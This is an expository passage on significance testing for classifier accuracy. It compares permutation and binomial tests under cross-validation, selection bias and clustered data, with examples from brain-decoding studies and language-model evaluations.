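Under cross-validation, permutation with retraining means repeating the entire cross-validation for each shuffle. *MVPA permutation schemes*, a paper on decoding brain activity, describes two ways to do this. The "dataset-wise" scheme relabels the cases once, before cross-validation starts, and the "fold-wise" scheme relabels each fold independently. The proof applies directly to the dataset-wise scheme. In the true data, a case has the same label whether it is in the training part or the test part, and the shuffled data should share that property.

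Golland and Fischl's main example shows how much computing this can take. They compared the thickness of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, in 50 patients with Alzheimer-type dementia and 50 healthy people of matched age. Mukherjee and colleagues, who analysed the same comparison, report over 300,000 thickness measurements per person. For each combination of training and test size, Golland and Fischl split the data at random 1,000 times, trained a linear classifier on each split and averaged the test errors. They repeated this for 10,000 shuffles, training ten million classifiers per combination.

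The results also show that a p-value is a poor measure of accuracy. With 40 training scans, the accuracy was about 70% regardless of how many scans Golland and Fischl tested in each split, but the p-value fell from 0.17 with 10 test scans to 0.05 with 20 and 0.007 with 40. It fell because a classifier trained on shuffled labels is less likely to score 70% when it is tested on more scans.

A larger training set leaves fewer scans for testing. When Mukherjee and colleagues tested on every scan not used for training, the p-value first fell as the training set grew, because accuracy improved, then rose because too few scans remained for testing. It was lowest, at 0.02, with 50 of the 100 scans in training. An analyst can use this tradeoff to plan a study, but should not try several training sizes on the same data and report the lowest p-value as if it were the only one.

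### Fisher's exact test in the running example

With fixed predictions and two classes, the analyst doesn't need a computer to shuffle anything, because a formula gives the exact distribution. In the running example, the classifier answers A for 20 of the 40 test cases and B for the other 20. A shuffle deals the 20 A labels and 20 B labels at random to these cases. Let X be the number of A labels that land on cases with the prediction A. Then

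P(X = x) = C(20, x) × C(20, 20 − x) / C(40, 20).

This is the hypergeometric distribution, and the test based on it is Fisher's exact test for a two-by-two table. The true labels give X = 13, so the one-sided p-value is

P(X ≥ 13) = 0.056.

The binomial test gave 0.040 for the same 26 correct answers. The two p-values differ because shuffling holds the prediction counts fixed. If 13 A labels land on the 20 A predictions, the other 7 A labels must land on B predictions, which leaves 13 B labels for the remaining B predictions. The number correct is therefore always even, because it is twice the number of A labels that land on A predictions. The binomial distribution also gives probability to odd totals.

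| | Exactly 26 correct | More than 26 correct | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binomial test | 0.021 | 0.019 | 0.040 |
| Fixed predictions | 0.044 | 0.013 | 0.056 |

Without the odd totals, each even total has about twice the probability. Most of the p-value of 0.056 now comes from shuffles that tie with the observed score. The next possible total is 28, with a p-value of 0.013, so for this classifier a test at the 5% level has an actual false-positive rate of 1.3%. This coarseness is why, as Kim and colleagues say, fixed predictions can lead to a conservative threshold.

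The pattern depends on how many times the classifier predicts each label. A classifier that answered A 19 times and B 21 times could only score odd totals on this test set, and 27 correct would have a p-value of 0.028. Retraining on every shuffle produces classifiers that answer A different numbers of times, so both odd and even totals occur. If classifiers trained on shuffled labels in effect tossed a fair coin for each test case, their scores would follow the binomial distribution exactly, and the p-value for 26 correct would again be 0.040.

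Both p-values are valid for the running example, and both are equally borderline evidence. An analyst who computes both and reports the one below 0.05 is choosing the test by its result. The analyst should also check whether the software runs a one-sided or two-sided Fisher's test. R and SciPy give the two-sided p-value by default, which is 0.11 here.

Because shuffling holds the prediction counts fixed, the analyst doesn't have to work out what accuracy to expect from guessing when the classes are unequal. In the earlier test set, with 30 cases from one class and 10 from the other, a classifier that always predicts the larger class is right on 30 cases before and after any shuffle. Every shuffle ties with the true labels, so *b* equals *m* and the p-value is 1.

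The other classifier from that example was right on 21 of the 30 cases, including 8 of the 10 in the smaller class, but did not pass the binomial test against the larger class's share. It assigned 17 cases to the smaller class, including those 8. When the labels are shuffled, the probability that 8 or more of the smaller class's labels land on those 17 cases is only 0.008.

| Classifier | Correct | Binomial test against 50% | Binomial test against larger class | Fixed predictions |
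|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example (20 and 20 cases) | 26 | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.056 |
| Always names larger class (30 and 10) | 30 | 0.001 | 0.58 | 1 |
| Right on 21 of 30 and 8 of 10 | 29 | 0.003 | 0.72 | 0.008 |

With two classes and fixed predictions, accuracy, balanced accuracy and F1 all give the same p-value. Shuffling the labels doesn't change the class sizes or the prediction counts, so the number of true positives determines the other three cells of the confusion matrix. All three metrics rise as the number of true positives rises. The p-values can differ if the analyst retrains the classifier on each shuffle, because the prediction counts then change.

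### Repeating every choice in every shuffle

The proof requires the analyst to score all m + 1 labellings in the same way. An analyst who uses the true labels to choose features, and then keeps those features for the shuffles, breaks this condition. The features fit the true labels better than any shuffled ones, even if the match is due to chance.

Suppose that the 40 cases have 2,000 yes-or-no features, all set by coin tosses. Each feature has a 4% chance of agreeing with the labels in 26 or more cases, so about 80 of them will. The best of the 2,000 will typically agree in 30 or 31 cases. If the analyst picks that feature and then shuffles the labels, only about one shuffle in 1,000 will make it agree in as many cases, so the p-value will be about 0.001. If the analyst instead searches all 2,000 features again after each shuffle, the best feature will usually agree in about 30 cases too.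 The p-value is then as likely to be above one half as below it, as it should be when the features are unrelated to the labels.

Ambroise and McLachlan (2002), in *Selection bias in gene extraction on the basis of microarray gene-expression data*, measured this effect using measurements of 2,000 genes in each of 62 colon tissue samples, 40 from tumours and 22 normal. They shuffled the labels to make 20 data sets with nothing to learn. In each, they used a linear support vector machine classifier to discard the least useful genes step by step. When they selected genes using all the samples and cross-validated afterwards, the average error with 128 selected genes was close to zero.

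When Ambroise and McLachlan repeated the gene selection within each training set, the estimated error was between 40% and 45%. This is below 50% because the classes are unequal in size. A rule that ignored the genes and guessed each class at the rate it occurs would be wrong on about 46% of samples.

The true labels did contain information, but selecting genes before cross-validation still made the results look better than they were. With a different classifier and only three genes, the error on the true labels was 6.5% when selection came before cross-validation. When selection was done inside cross-validation, the error was about 15% with more than seven genes.

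A valid p-value doesn't show that the reported accuracy is unbiased. If the analyst selects genes before cross-validation, the accuracy is too high, but the p-value is still valid if the analyst repeats both steps for each shuffle. The shuffled data sets then get near-zero errors too, so a near-zero error with the true labels will not stand out. The p-value is not valid if the analyst selects genes once, with the true labels, and shuffles only afterwards.

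The same reasoning applies to tuning and to the choice of learning method. In *Optimal classifier selection and negative bias in error rate estimation*, Boulesteix and Strobl (2009) examined what happens when a researcher tries many classifiers and reports only the best. They combined ten common methods with various settings and ways of selecting genes to get 124 variants. They repeated the gene selection inside each training set, so each variant's error rate was a fair estimate when taken alone.

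They then shuffled the labels of two cancer data sets 20 times each and recorded the lowest error among the 124 variants for each shuffle. The median of these lowest errors was 31% for colon cancer and 41% for prostate cancer. At the colon median, a researcher who reported only the best variant would have claimed 69% accuracy, even though the shuffled labels had no real relationship to the data.

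Picking the best of 124 attempts accounts for only part of that 69% accuracy. The colon data appear to be the widely used set that Ambroise and McLachlan studied, in which 65% of the samples are tumours, so always answering "tumour" would give an error of 35%. Still, most readers would see an error of 31% as a modest success, and a valid p-value has to allow for the 124 attempts.

To correct for having tried 124 variants, the analyst runs all of them on every shuffle and records the best accuracy each time. The p-value comes from comparing the best accuracy on the true labels with these shuffled-label results. This accounts for similarity between the variants. If they all made the same predictions, the best accuracy on each shuffle would equal that of any single variant.

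Repeating the choice of the best classifier for each shuffle takes almost no computation when the predictions are fixed and the test set is separate. Suppose an analyst tests six trained classifiers on the 40 balanced cases, each answers A 20 times, and the best gets 26 right. For each shuffle of the test labels, the analyst scores all six and keeps the highest score. If the six sets of predictions are unrelated, the p-value is about 0.29, compared with 0.056 for a single classifier tested alone. If the classifiers mostly agree, it will be closer to 0.056.

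If the predictions stay fixed while the labels are shuffled, the analyst does not need to repeat choices that were made without the test labels. For example, a team can try thousands of models on the training data and evaluate only one on the test set. The proof still applies because that model was chosen without using the test labels and is therefore a fixed rule with respect to them.

Boulesteix and Strobl used "balanced" shuffles, which spread the new labels evenly over both true classes so that no shuffled labelling resembled the true one. This is sensible for creating data without information, but analysts should not copy it for a test. For a p-value, the shuffles must come from the same set of arrangements as the true labelling, and that set includes some that happen to resemble the true one.

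### Two studies from 2026

Kwon, Somaiya and colleagues (2026) used fixed predictions in *MegNIST, A Benchmark for Non-Invasive Inner Speech Decoding*. One volunteer silently repeated the digits zero to nine while a scanner recorded the brain's magnetic fields. The researchers trained a small neural network to recognise the digits from 10,000 recordings and used another 1,000 to choose its size. The test set was a separate run of 1,000 recordings, 100 for each digit.

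The network got 22.6% of the test cases right. Kwon and colleagues kept its predictions and shuffled the test labels 100,000 times. The median accuracy on the shuffled labels was 10.0%, as expected with ten equally common digits, and an accuracy of 12.3% would have been significant at the 1% level. No shuffle reached 22.6%, so the p-value was 1/100,001, or about 0.00001.

When *b* is zero, the p-value depends only on the number of shuffles. With 999 shuffles, the same result would have had a p-value of 0.001. The observed score of 226 is about 13 standard deviations above the 100 expected by chance, so the exact p-value would be far smaller than either figure.

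Kwon and colleagues chose the network almost without using the test labels. They trained ten networks of the chosen size from different random seeds and wanted one with a typical score on the validation data. Four were equally typical, so they took the one whose test accuracy was closest to the median. Strictly, each shuffle should repeat this tie-break. The tie-break made no practical difference, because it favoured an average network over a lucky one and the ten test accuracies had a standard deviation of only 0.8 percentage points.

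In *Spectral and Directed Connectivity EEG Markers for Classifying Alzheimer’s Disease, Frontotemporal Dementia*, Šverko, Vlahinić and colleagues (2026) analysed far less data. Their recordings of electrical brain activity came from 88 people: 36 with Alzheimer's disease, 23 with frontotemporal dementia and 29 healthy controls. They estimated balanced accuracy by five-fold cross-validation, with an inner round of cross-validation in each training set to choose the number of features and tune the classifier. For each of 1,000 shuffles, they retrained the classifier by repeating the whole process, including feature selection and tuning.

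| Task | Balanced accuracy | Average over shuffles | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three groups | 58.5% | 33.4% | 0.001 |
| Dementia or healthy | 71.0% | 50.0% | 0.001 |
| Alzheimer's or frontotemporal | 54.8% | 50.1% | 0.270 |

For the first two tasks, no shuffle gave an accuracy as high as the true diagnoses did, so the p-value for each was 1/1,001. For telling the two dementias apart, the true diagnoses gave an accuracy of 54.8%, and 269 of the 1,000 shuffles gave at least that, so this procedure often reaches 54.8% even when the labels are unrelated to the data.

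To save time, Šverko and colleagues tried fewer settings in the permutation test than in their main analysis. With ten combinations of settings instead of up to 32 for the three-group task, each shuffle needed about 205 training runs instead of up to 645. They also recalculated the accuracy for the true labels with the reduced settings, which was correct because the true and shuffled labels should be tested with the same procedure. For the two dementias, using the main analysis's accuracy of 58.4% instead would probably not have changed the conclusion, since it is only about 1.1 standard deviations above the average accuracy with shuffled labels.

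For each task, Šverko and colleagues ran the shuffles only on whichever of three feature sets had the highest balanced accuracy in the main analysis, so the test did not account for that choice. A stricter test would have run all three sets on every shuffle and kept the best score. Choosing the best of three can roughly triple a p-value at most, so the two significant results would still have p-values of about 0.003, but a result with a p-value of 0.03 might no longer have been significant.

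## Binomial and permutation tests on cross-validated accuracy

Suppose the 26 correct answers out of 40 came from ten-fold cross-validation instead of a separate test set. Many researchers would still run the binomial test on the total and report a p-value of 0.040, as if one classifier had labelled 40 independent cases. Others argue that this p-value is wrong and that the analyst should shuffle the labels and repeat the whole cross-validation for each shuffle. Most of this debate has been in brain research, where data sets are small and accuracies are often only a little above chance.

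### Both tests on random data

Noirhomme, Lesenfants and colleagues (2014), in *Biased binomial assessment of cross-validated estimation of classification accuracies*, tried both tests on data whose features and labels were random zeros and ones, so every significant result was a false positive. The data sets had 100 cases with 40 features, 50 cases with 20, or 30 cases with 10. For each size, they used leave-one-out, 10-fold, 5-fold and 2-fold cross-validation. They ran all but leave-one-out ten times with new random splits and averaged the results.

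Each combination of size and scheme had 10,000 simulated data sets, and the classifier was linear discriminant analysis. The permutation test used 999 shuffles. The table shows how often each test gave a significant result at the 5% level.

| Cross-validation | Binomial, 100 cases | Binomial, 50 cases | Binomial, 30 cases | Permutation, any size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 8% | 10% | 9% | 4% |
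| 10-fold, ten times | 7% | 7% | 7% | 5% |
| 5-fold, ten times | 5% | 4% | 5% | 5% |
| 2-fold, ten times | 0% | 1% | 1% | 5% |

With leave-one-out, the binomial test produced nearly twice as many false positives as it should, and three times as many at the 1% level. The 10% false-positive rate for 50 cases slightly overstates the problem, because the threshold there was 62% correct, which a fair coin reaches 5.9% of the time rather than 5%. With repeated 2-fold cross-validation, the test almost never rejected the null hypothesis, so it would also miss many real effects. It performed well with repeated 5-fold cross-validation only because two opposite errors happened to cancel.

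### Why the spread is wrong

The labels in these simulations were assigned by fair coin toss, so a held-out case's label was independent of the classifier's training data. The expected accuracy was therefore 50% under every scheme, and only the spread around 50% differed from that of the binomial distribution. Cross-validation widens the spread because each case that tests one classifier also helps to train the others.

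A simple learning procedure with one yes-or-no feature shows how this happens. It learns only whether "yes" goes with label A or label B, choosing whichever pairing is right more often in the training cases. Suppose 40 cases are labelled by coin toss. If pairing "yes" with A is right for 26 of them, leaving out one case never changes the choice, so leave-one-out cross-validation gives 26 correct. If that pairing is right for only 14, the procedure chooses the opposite one and again gets 26 correct. The probability of 26 or more correct is therefore 8.1%, double the binomial figure of 4.0%.

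The average is still exactly 50% because about 12.5% of data sets split 20 to 20 and score zero. In these data sets, leaving out any case puts its pairing in the minority, 19 to 20, so the procedure misclassifies all 40 cases.

With larger feature sets, the dependence is harder to trace, but weak correlations between pairs of cases still add up. For 100 cases, an average correlation of about 0.005 raises the false-positive rate from 4.4% to 8%. The permutation test avoids this problem because every shuffled dataset goes through the same cross-validation and has the same dependence.

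Repeating the cross-validation narrows the spread of accuracies expected by chance. In ten repetitions, ten different classifiers label each case. When the labels are random, these classifiers often disagree, so a case might count as 0.6 correct instead of 0 or 1. These averages vary less than coin tosses, but the binomial test still treats each case as a single toss. The effect is largest for 2-fold cross-validation, where each classifier trains on only half the data and a new split can change it a lot.

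Noirhomme and colleagues separated the two effects by taking the training folds from one random data set and the test folds from another, so that no test case was used for training. Leave-one-out results then followed the binomial distribution, while the repeated schemes still had a narrower spread. With ordinary cross-validation and no repetitions, all four schemes had a wider spread than the binomial. Most of the narrowing came within the first ten repetitions, and continuing to 20 changed little.

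The number of features matters too. With leave-one-out, 100 cases and a linear support vector machine, the binomial test's false-positive rate fell as features were added:

| Features | 40 | 100 | 400 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positives at the 5% level | 13% | 7% | 8% | 6% | 5% | 2% |

The permutation test stayed at 4% to 5% throughout. Noirhomme and colleagues suggest that a classifier with many features overfits and is therefore less likely to score highly on held-out cases. The simulation shows the narrowing but doesn't test that explanation.

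The false-positive rate also depends on the classifier. With 40 features, it was 8% for linear discriminant analysis and 13% for the support vector machine. A single correction factor therefore can't repair the binomial test, because the right factor would depend on the classifier and the number of features, folds and repetitions.

### Coma survivors and Parkinson's disease

The same paper re-examined a study of 16 patients who had survived a coma with severe brain damage. Doctors had diagnosed 13 as minimally conscious and three as in a vegetative state. The patients heard the words "yes", "no", "stop" and "go" in random order and had to count either "yes" or "no". A classifier then predicted from their brain waves which of the four words they were attending to. Each patient completed 14 trials, and chance accuracy was 25%.

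Three patients passed the binomial test, which requires at least 7 correct out of 14. Only one passed the permutation test:

| Correct out of 14 | Binomial p-value | Permutation p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.038 | 0.06 |
| 7 | 0.038 | 0.08 |
| 8 | 0.010 | 0.03 |

Two patients with the same score have different permutation p-values because the shuffled scores depend on each patient's own recordings.

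When Noirhomme and colleagues switched to 2-fold cross-validation with ten repetitions, the accuracies for these three patients fell to 6%, 31% and 39%, all well below the binomial threshold of 50%. But the patient with 39%, the same one who had passed before, passed the permutation test (p = 0.046) because repetition had narrowed the spread of accuracies on shuffled labels.

One significant result among 16 patients is weak evidence. If none of them had been following the instructions, testing each patient at the 5% level would still have produced at least one false positive more than half the time. No patient's result remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

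In the Parkinson's data, the binomial test was stricter than the permutation test. Fourteen patients and 15 healthy people imagined standing, walking comfortably and walking briskly in a brain scanner, and a support vector machine was trained to distinguish the two groups. Using 140,305 locations across the whole brain and both walking tasks, it reached a balanced accuracy of 62%, which was significant in the permutation test but below the binomial threshold of 66%. The simulations suggest that accuracies under permutation would have a narrow spread with so many features and so few people.

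Restricting the classifier to brain areas involved in walking raised the balanced accuracy to 66%, right at the threshold. The paper's text reports this as significant under the binomial test, but its results table does not. An exact binomial test would require 20 correct out of 29, or 69%.

### The case for the binomial test

*A Study of Cross-Validation and Bootstrap for Accuracy Estimation and Model Selection* (Kohavi, 1995) contains an argument that could be used to defend the binomial test. Kohavi calls a learning procedure stable on a data set if leaving out any of the folds doesn't change its classifier's predictions. The ten classifiers in ten-fold cross-validation are then effectively one rule. Kohavi argues that if this rule has accuracy A, the number of correct predictions is binomial and the variance of the measured accuracy is A(1 − A)/n, whatever the number of folds. Kohavi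 expected leave-one-out to be the most stable scheme because it removes the least data.

Noirhomme and colleagues found that, without repetition, leave-one-out deviated most from the binomial distribution. The procedure with one yes-or-no feature shows how this can happen. When 26 cases fit one pairing, all 40 classifiers are identical, so the procedure is perfectly stable on that data set. The binomial p-value is still half what it should be, because the procedure uses the same 40 cases to choose the rule and to test it. For the binomial distribution to hold, the procedure would also have to produce nearly the same rule on other samples from the population.

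A real signal makes different samples more likely to produce the same rule. If "yes" goes with A for 80% of the population, almost every sample of 40 will do so. Under the null hypothesis, the rule depends only on chance, so a procedure can be least stable in the situation used to calculate the p-value.

The interval by Bayle and colleagues also relies on stability, and *Model Class Selection* (2025) compares models under a similar condition. With stability and a large data set, the cross-validated accuracy is approximately normal around the average true accuracy of the classifiers trained in the folds. If the classes are equally common and the features carry no information about the labels, each of these classifiers has a true accuracy of 50%. The binomial test should therefore be approximately right for a stable procedure on a large dataset, but not necessarily on one with 40 cases.

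Kohavi also gives an example in which leave-one-out fails completely. With three equally common species of iris, a procedure that always predicts the most common training label should be right on a third of new cases. In a data set with 50 flowers of each species, however, leaving out a flower puts its species in the minority, so the procedure always gets that flower wrong and the estimated accuracy is 0%. With 20 cases in each of two classes, the procedure would score 0 out of 40. The binomial distribution gives this score a probability of less than one in a trillion, but the procedure would also score 0 on every shuffle of the labels, so the permutation p-value would be 1.

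### Similar thresholds on Gaussian noise

Combrisson and Jerbi (2015), in *Exceeding chance level by chance*, are more favourable to the binomial test. Their main concern was that many neuroscientists compared an accuracy with 50% without doing a statistical test. They showed that two-class accuracies of 70% can occur by chance on small sets of random numbers, and they recommended using either a binomial or a permutation test.

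One study compared binomial and permutation thresholds by cross-validating a linear discriminant analysis on normally distributed noise, with 20 to 500 cases and 10,000 label shuffles. The permutation thresholds were close to the binomial ones but slightly stricter for small samples, a difference that soon disappeared as the samples grew. The binomial thresholds also looked reasonable on real recordings from eight people, made before the event the classifier was meant to detect.

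These findings conflict less with those of Noirhomme and colleagues than they seem to. If the scores on 100 cases are spread widely enough to give 8% false positives, the correct threshold is about 61% instead of 59%. This difference accounts for all the excess false positives, even though it looks negligible on a graph of thresholds.

The papers disagree about repetition. Combrisson and Jerbi found that repeating cross-validation five or 20 times hardly reduced the spread, probably because their classifiers were more stable. If a classifier gives the same answer to a case after every new split, averaging over splits changes nothing. Noirhomme and colleagues used 40 features for 100 cases, which allows a linear discriminant analysis to vary much more between splits.

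Combrisson and Jerbi cite the earlier simulations and accept that the binomial formula may be unsuitable below about 100 cases. They suggest running both tests on part of the data to see whether the binomial test, which is faster, is good enough. This is sensible for a study with thousands of tests. For a single accuracy, the analyst might as well report the permutation test. With leave-one-out and 100 cases, 999 shuffles take about 100,000 training runs, but Noirhomme and colleagues needed only a few seconds for the tests on their two clinical data sets.

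Computing time still influences the choice between binomial and permutation tests. *Investigating singing imagery as an additional or alternative control task*, a 2026 study of brain-computer interfaces, used binomial thresholds for most of its analyses and added label permutation only for its six-class task, which had few enough combinations to make the extra computation practical.

Combrisson and Jerbi also supply a look-up table of binomial thresholds. An accuracy has to exceed the table's entry to be significant, although the heading describes the entries as the minimum accuracy for significance. For 40 cases and two classes, the entry at the 5% level is 62.5%, or 25 correct, but the p-value for 25 correct is 0.077. The MATLAB function behind the table returns the smallest count whose cumulative probability is at least 95%, so the probability of reaching that count by chance can be above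 5%.

| Cases and classes | Printed threshold | p-value if reached | Next possible score | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 cases, two classes | 70.0% | 0.058 | 75.0% | 0.021 |
| 40 cases, two classes | 62.5% | 0.077 | 65.0% | 0.040 |
| 100 cases, two classes | 58.0% | 0.067 | 59.0% | 0.044 |
| 20 cases, four classes | 40.0% | 0.102 | 45.0% | 0.041 |

Elsewhere the paper correctly describes the thresholds as values that an accuracy must exceed, but its worked example contains another slip. It gives the threshold for 40 cases at the 0.1% level as 70%, where the table has 75%. The p-value for 28 correct out of 40 (70%) is 0.008, well above 0.001.

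### Trials in blocks

So far the cases have been independent, and only cross-validation has linked their results, but in brain recordings the cases themselves are often dependent. Functional MRI measures changes in blood flow, which follow brain activity with a delay of several seconds, so scans taken close together look alike. If a person does one task for half a minute and then switches to another, neighbouring scans usually also have the same label.

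Schreiber and Krekelberg (2013), in *The Statistical Analysis of Multi-Voxel Patterns in Functional Imaging*, simulated such an experiment with pure noise. Two tasks alternated in 32-second blocks, with a scan every two seconds. When they chose test scans at random, the classifier scored well above 50%, because most test scans had close neighbours in the training data. Leaving out whole blocks brought the average back to 50%, but accuracy on individual data sets was still often between 60% and 70%.

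They then applied several tests to 1,000 of these noise data sets, each with 15 blocks of each task. The result of the binomial test depended on what they counted as a coin toss. When they counted each of the 15 test sets as one toss, the result was never significant, because each test set's accuracy was an average over many scans and varied much less than a toss. They then tested each block ten times, each time with a different partner from the other task, and counted 150 tosses. The result was now significant in 16% of the data sets, although the amount of data was the same. A t-test on the test sets' accuracies gave too many false positives even without this repetition.

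Shuffling the labels of single scans also gave too many false positives. It breaks up the runs of similar scans with the same label, so the shuffled scores vary less than the real one. Shuffling the labels of whole blocks preserves the runs, and it gave the intended false-positive rate of 5%. A permutation test is therefore no safer than a binomial test if it shuffles units that are not exchangeable.

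*The Decoding Toolbox (TDT)*, which describes a software package for analysing brain scans, tells users not to run binomial tests on cross-validated accuracies, citing both this study and the one by Noirhomme and colleagues.

### The dispute over awareness in the vegetative state

In 2011, Damian Cruse and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* that three of 16 patients in a vegetative state could follow commands. The researchers asked the patients to imagine moving their right hand whenever they heard a tone in some blocks of trials, and their toes in others. A support vector machine classified the trials as hand or toe using 30,000 features of the patients' brain waves. The researchers trained it on all blocks except one neighbouring hand-and-toe pair and tested it on that pair. They then applied a binomial test to the total number of correctly classified trials.

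A group at Weill Cornell Medical College objected that something else might have changed over time in step with the tasks. Cruse, Chennu and colleagues (2012) replied, under the original title *Bedside detection of awareness in the vegetative state*, that the blocks were in random order to prevent this. They also pointed to healthy volunteers who had heard the same instructions but let their minds wander. None of these volunteers produced a significant result, whereas 75% did when they followed the commands. The three patients' results were also significant after the tone but not before it.

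Cruse's team then shared its data and software with the critics. Goldfine, Bardin and colleagues (2013), in *Reanalysis of "Bedside detection of awareness in the vegetative state"*, reproduced the original accuracies but rejected the test. The healthy volunteers' recordings generally met its assumptions, but in the patients' recordings, trials within a block resembled each other more than trials from different blocks, probably because muscle activity and alertness fluctuated during the session. This weakens the mind-wandering control, because data from healthy people without these fluctuations cannot be used to estimate how often the fluctuations cause false positives.

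Their supplement, *Webappendix for Reanalysis of "Bedside detection of awareness in the vegetative state"*, uses coin tosses to explain the problem. Suppose someone tosses a coin ten times and writes down each result ten times. The record looks like 100 tosses, but it will contain fewer than 40 or more than 60 heads about 34% of the time, compared with 3.5% for 100 real tosses. The patients' results were also extreme more often than expected. Six of the 16 had a two-sided binomial p-value below 0.05, when chance alone would produce about one, and in two of those six the classifier did worse than guessing.

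The reanalysis tested the classifier on every possible pairing of a hand block with a toe block, instead of only neighbouring ones, and replaced the binomial test with a permutation test that relabelled whole blocks.

| Patient | Trials | Accuracy, neighbouring blocks | Binomial p-value | Accuracy, all pairings | Block permutation p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 202 | 61.4% | 0.0015 | 56.4% | 0.093 |
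| 12 | 146 | 71.2% | 0.0000003 | 59.5% | 0.065 |
| 13 | 96 | 78.1% | 0.00000003 | 80.2% | 0.029 |

For patients 1 and 12, accuracy fell considerably when the two test blocks were further apart in time. Patient 13's accuracy did not fall, and only the significance test changed. This patient had four "hand" blocks and four "toe" blocks. There are 70 ways to assign those labels to the eight blocks, but swapping the two names doesn't change the accuracy, which leaves 35. The true labelling gave the highest accuracy of the 35, so the p-value was 1/35, or 0.029, the lowest possible for this patient.

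No patient's result remained significant after correction for testing 16 people. With the simplest correction, a patient would have needed a p-value of about 0.003. Eleven of the 16 had five or fewer pairs of blocks, so their p-values could not have gone below 0.0079 however well the classifier did. Their nonsignificant results are therefore weak evidence about whether they were aware. Goldfine and colleagues conclude that the original method gave no convincing evidence of awareness, not that the patients were unaware.

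They doubted patient 13's result for two further reasons. First, when they repeated the analysis of the half-second before the tone, this patient's result was also significant (p = 0.010). Cruse confirmed the figure and said the original article should have described the p-values as above 0.01, not above 0.05. Second, they separately analysed the strength of the brain waves and found the changes expected from imagined movement in all five healthy volunteers whose data they had, but in none of the patients.

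One of the journal's reviewers defended the binomial test as appropriate for the distribution of the data. Goldfine and colleagues replied that this depends on whether each trial is an independent test of the classifier, which cannot be determined from the accuracies themselves. *The Lancet* printed the reanalysis in January 2013 together with a second reply from Cruse, Chennu and colleagues (2013).

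Goldfine and colleagues have the stronger case on the validity of the binomial test, since the patients' recordings visibly violate its main assumption. It is less clear whether to correct for the number of patients. Quentin Noirhomme, a co-author of the reanalysis, and colleagues later argued that a study to validate a method needs the correction, but that a diagnostic threshold should not depend on how many other patients a clinic has tested. They would set that threshold using the accuracies of a large group of patients and healthy people.

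### An independent test set

Both sides accept the binomial test for a single trained classifier scored on an independent test set. Noirhomme and colleagues simulated this case by training on one random data set and testing once on another. The scores matched the binomial distribution for every size they tried, and they call the test "perfectly valid" for such data.

In *Distributed neural representations of conditioned threat in the human brain* (2024), researchers trained a classifier to recognise from brain scans whether a person was seeing a stimulus that signalled a threat. They tested its cross-validated accuracy with a permutation test, shuffling the labels 1,000 times and repeating the cross-validation each time. They used binomial tests for the finished classifier's accuracy on seven data sets from outside the study.

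Many clinical studies cannot divide their data into a training set and a separate test set. The coma survivors, for example, could manage only 14 trials each, which is too few to split.

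## Repeated measurements, patients and groups

Forty test recordings may come from ten patients, four from each. A classifier that gets one of a patient's recordings wrong will often get the other three wrong too, because all four share anatomy, illness and equipment. The 40 results then contain less information than results from 40 different patients. Several questions about one text cause the same problem, as do measurements taken seconds apart. Statisticians call a set of related cases a cluster.

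### How much the variance grows

Suppose that every cluster contains *m* cases. Let *v* be the variance of the result on one case (1 if right, 0 if wrong), and *r* the correlation between the results on two cases from the same cluster. Each of the *n* cases has m − 1 partners in its cluster and a covariance of *rv* with each of them, so the variance of the measured accuracy is

[nv + n(m − 1)rv]/n² = (v/n) × [1 + (m − 1)r].

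The factor 1 + (m − 1)r is the variance inflation, which survey statisticians call the design effect. With four recordings per patient and r = 0.5, it is 2.5, so the 40 recordings give the same precision as 16 independent cases. The standard error in the running example rises by a factor of √2.5, from 0.075 to 0.119, and the Wald interval widens from 50%–80% to 42%–88%.

Recording the same ten patients more often would barely reduce the standard error, which would still be 0.107 with 400 recordings each. Testing 40 patients once each would bring it back to 0.075.

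Consecutive measurements have no natural cluster boundaries, but correlation between them has a similar effect. If neighbouring results have a correlation of 0.5, and the correlation halves with each further step, the variance of the accuracy over 40 consecutive cases is 2.9 times what it would be if the results were independent. An analyst can cut such a series into blocks and treat each block as a cluster, as long as the blocks are much longer than the span over which results are correlated.

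Whether patients count as clusters also depends on the claim. A brain-computer interface built for one person needs to work only for that person, so differences between people add no uncertainty. The economist Alberto Abadie and colleagues showed that the need for a cluster adjustment depends on how researchers drew the sample, not only on whether results within a cluster are correlated. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites this work.

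The formula assumes that no test patient's data was used in training. If one patient's recordings are in both the training and test sets, the accuracy itself is usually too high. *Beyond Perfect Scores* (Wadduwage, Jayakody and Zimianitis, 2026) cites a study of three-dimensional medical scans in which splitting the data by image rather than by person inflated accuracy by up to 30%.

### Clustered standard errors for language models

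Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, brought this adjustment to tests of language models, many of which ask several questions about one passage. The clustered standard error estimates the covariance from the data, so the analyst needs no value for *r*:

SE² = SE₀² + (1/n²) Σ_c Σ_i Σ_{j≠i} (s_{i,c} − s̄)(s_{j,c} − s̄).

Here SE₀ is the ordinary standard error, s_{i,c} is the score on question i of cluster c, and s̄ is the average score. If answers in a cluster tend to be right or wrong together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows.

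In the running example, suppose the five patients in class A have 4, 4, 4, 1 and 0 correct recordings, and the five in class B have 4, 4, 2, 2 and 1. The total is 26, and the formula gives a standard error of 0.119. These counts correspond to an *r* of about 0.49.

Miller calculated both standard errors for Anthropic's models on three tests. DROP and RACE-H are reading tests, and MGSM has 250 mathematics questions, each in ten languages. The last column shows the value of *r* that would explain the increase if all clusters were the same size.

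| Test | Questions | Clusters | Ordinary SE | Clustered SE | Implied *r* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 0.54 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 0.28 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.1 |

The adjustment matters most for DROP because its clusters are the largest, with about 16 questions per passage, and its correlation is the strongest. Miller concludes that the intervals for reading tests in Meta's Llama 3 report are probably too narrow.

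Repeated answers to the same question also form a cluster. Miller recommends averaging the answers to each question and calculating the standard error from those averages. *evalci* (2026), which describes a Python library for comparing language models, attributes Miller's threefold increase in the standard error to repeated answers, but that figure comes from different questions about the same passage.

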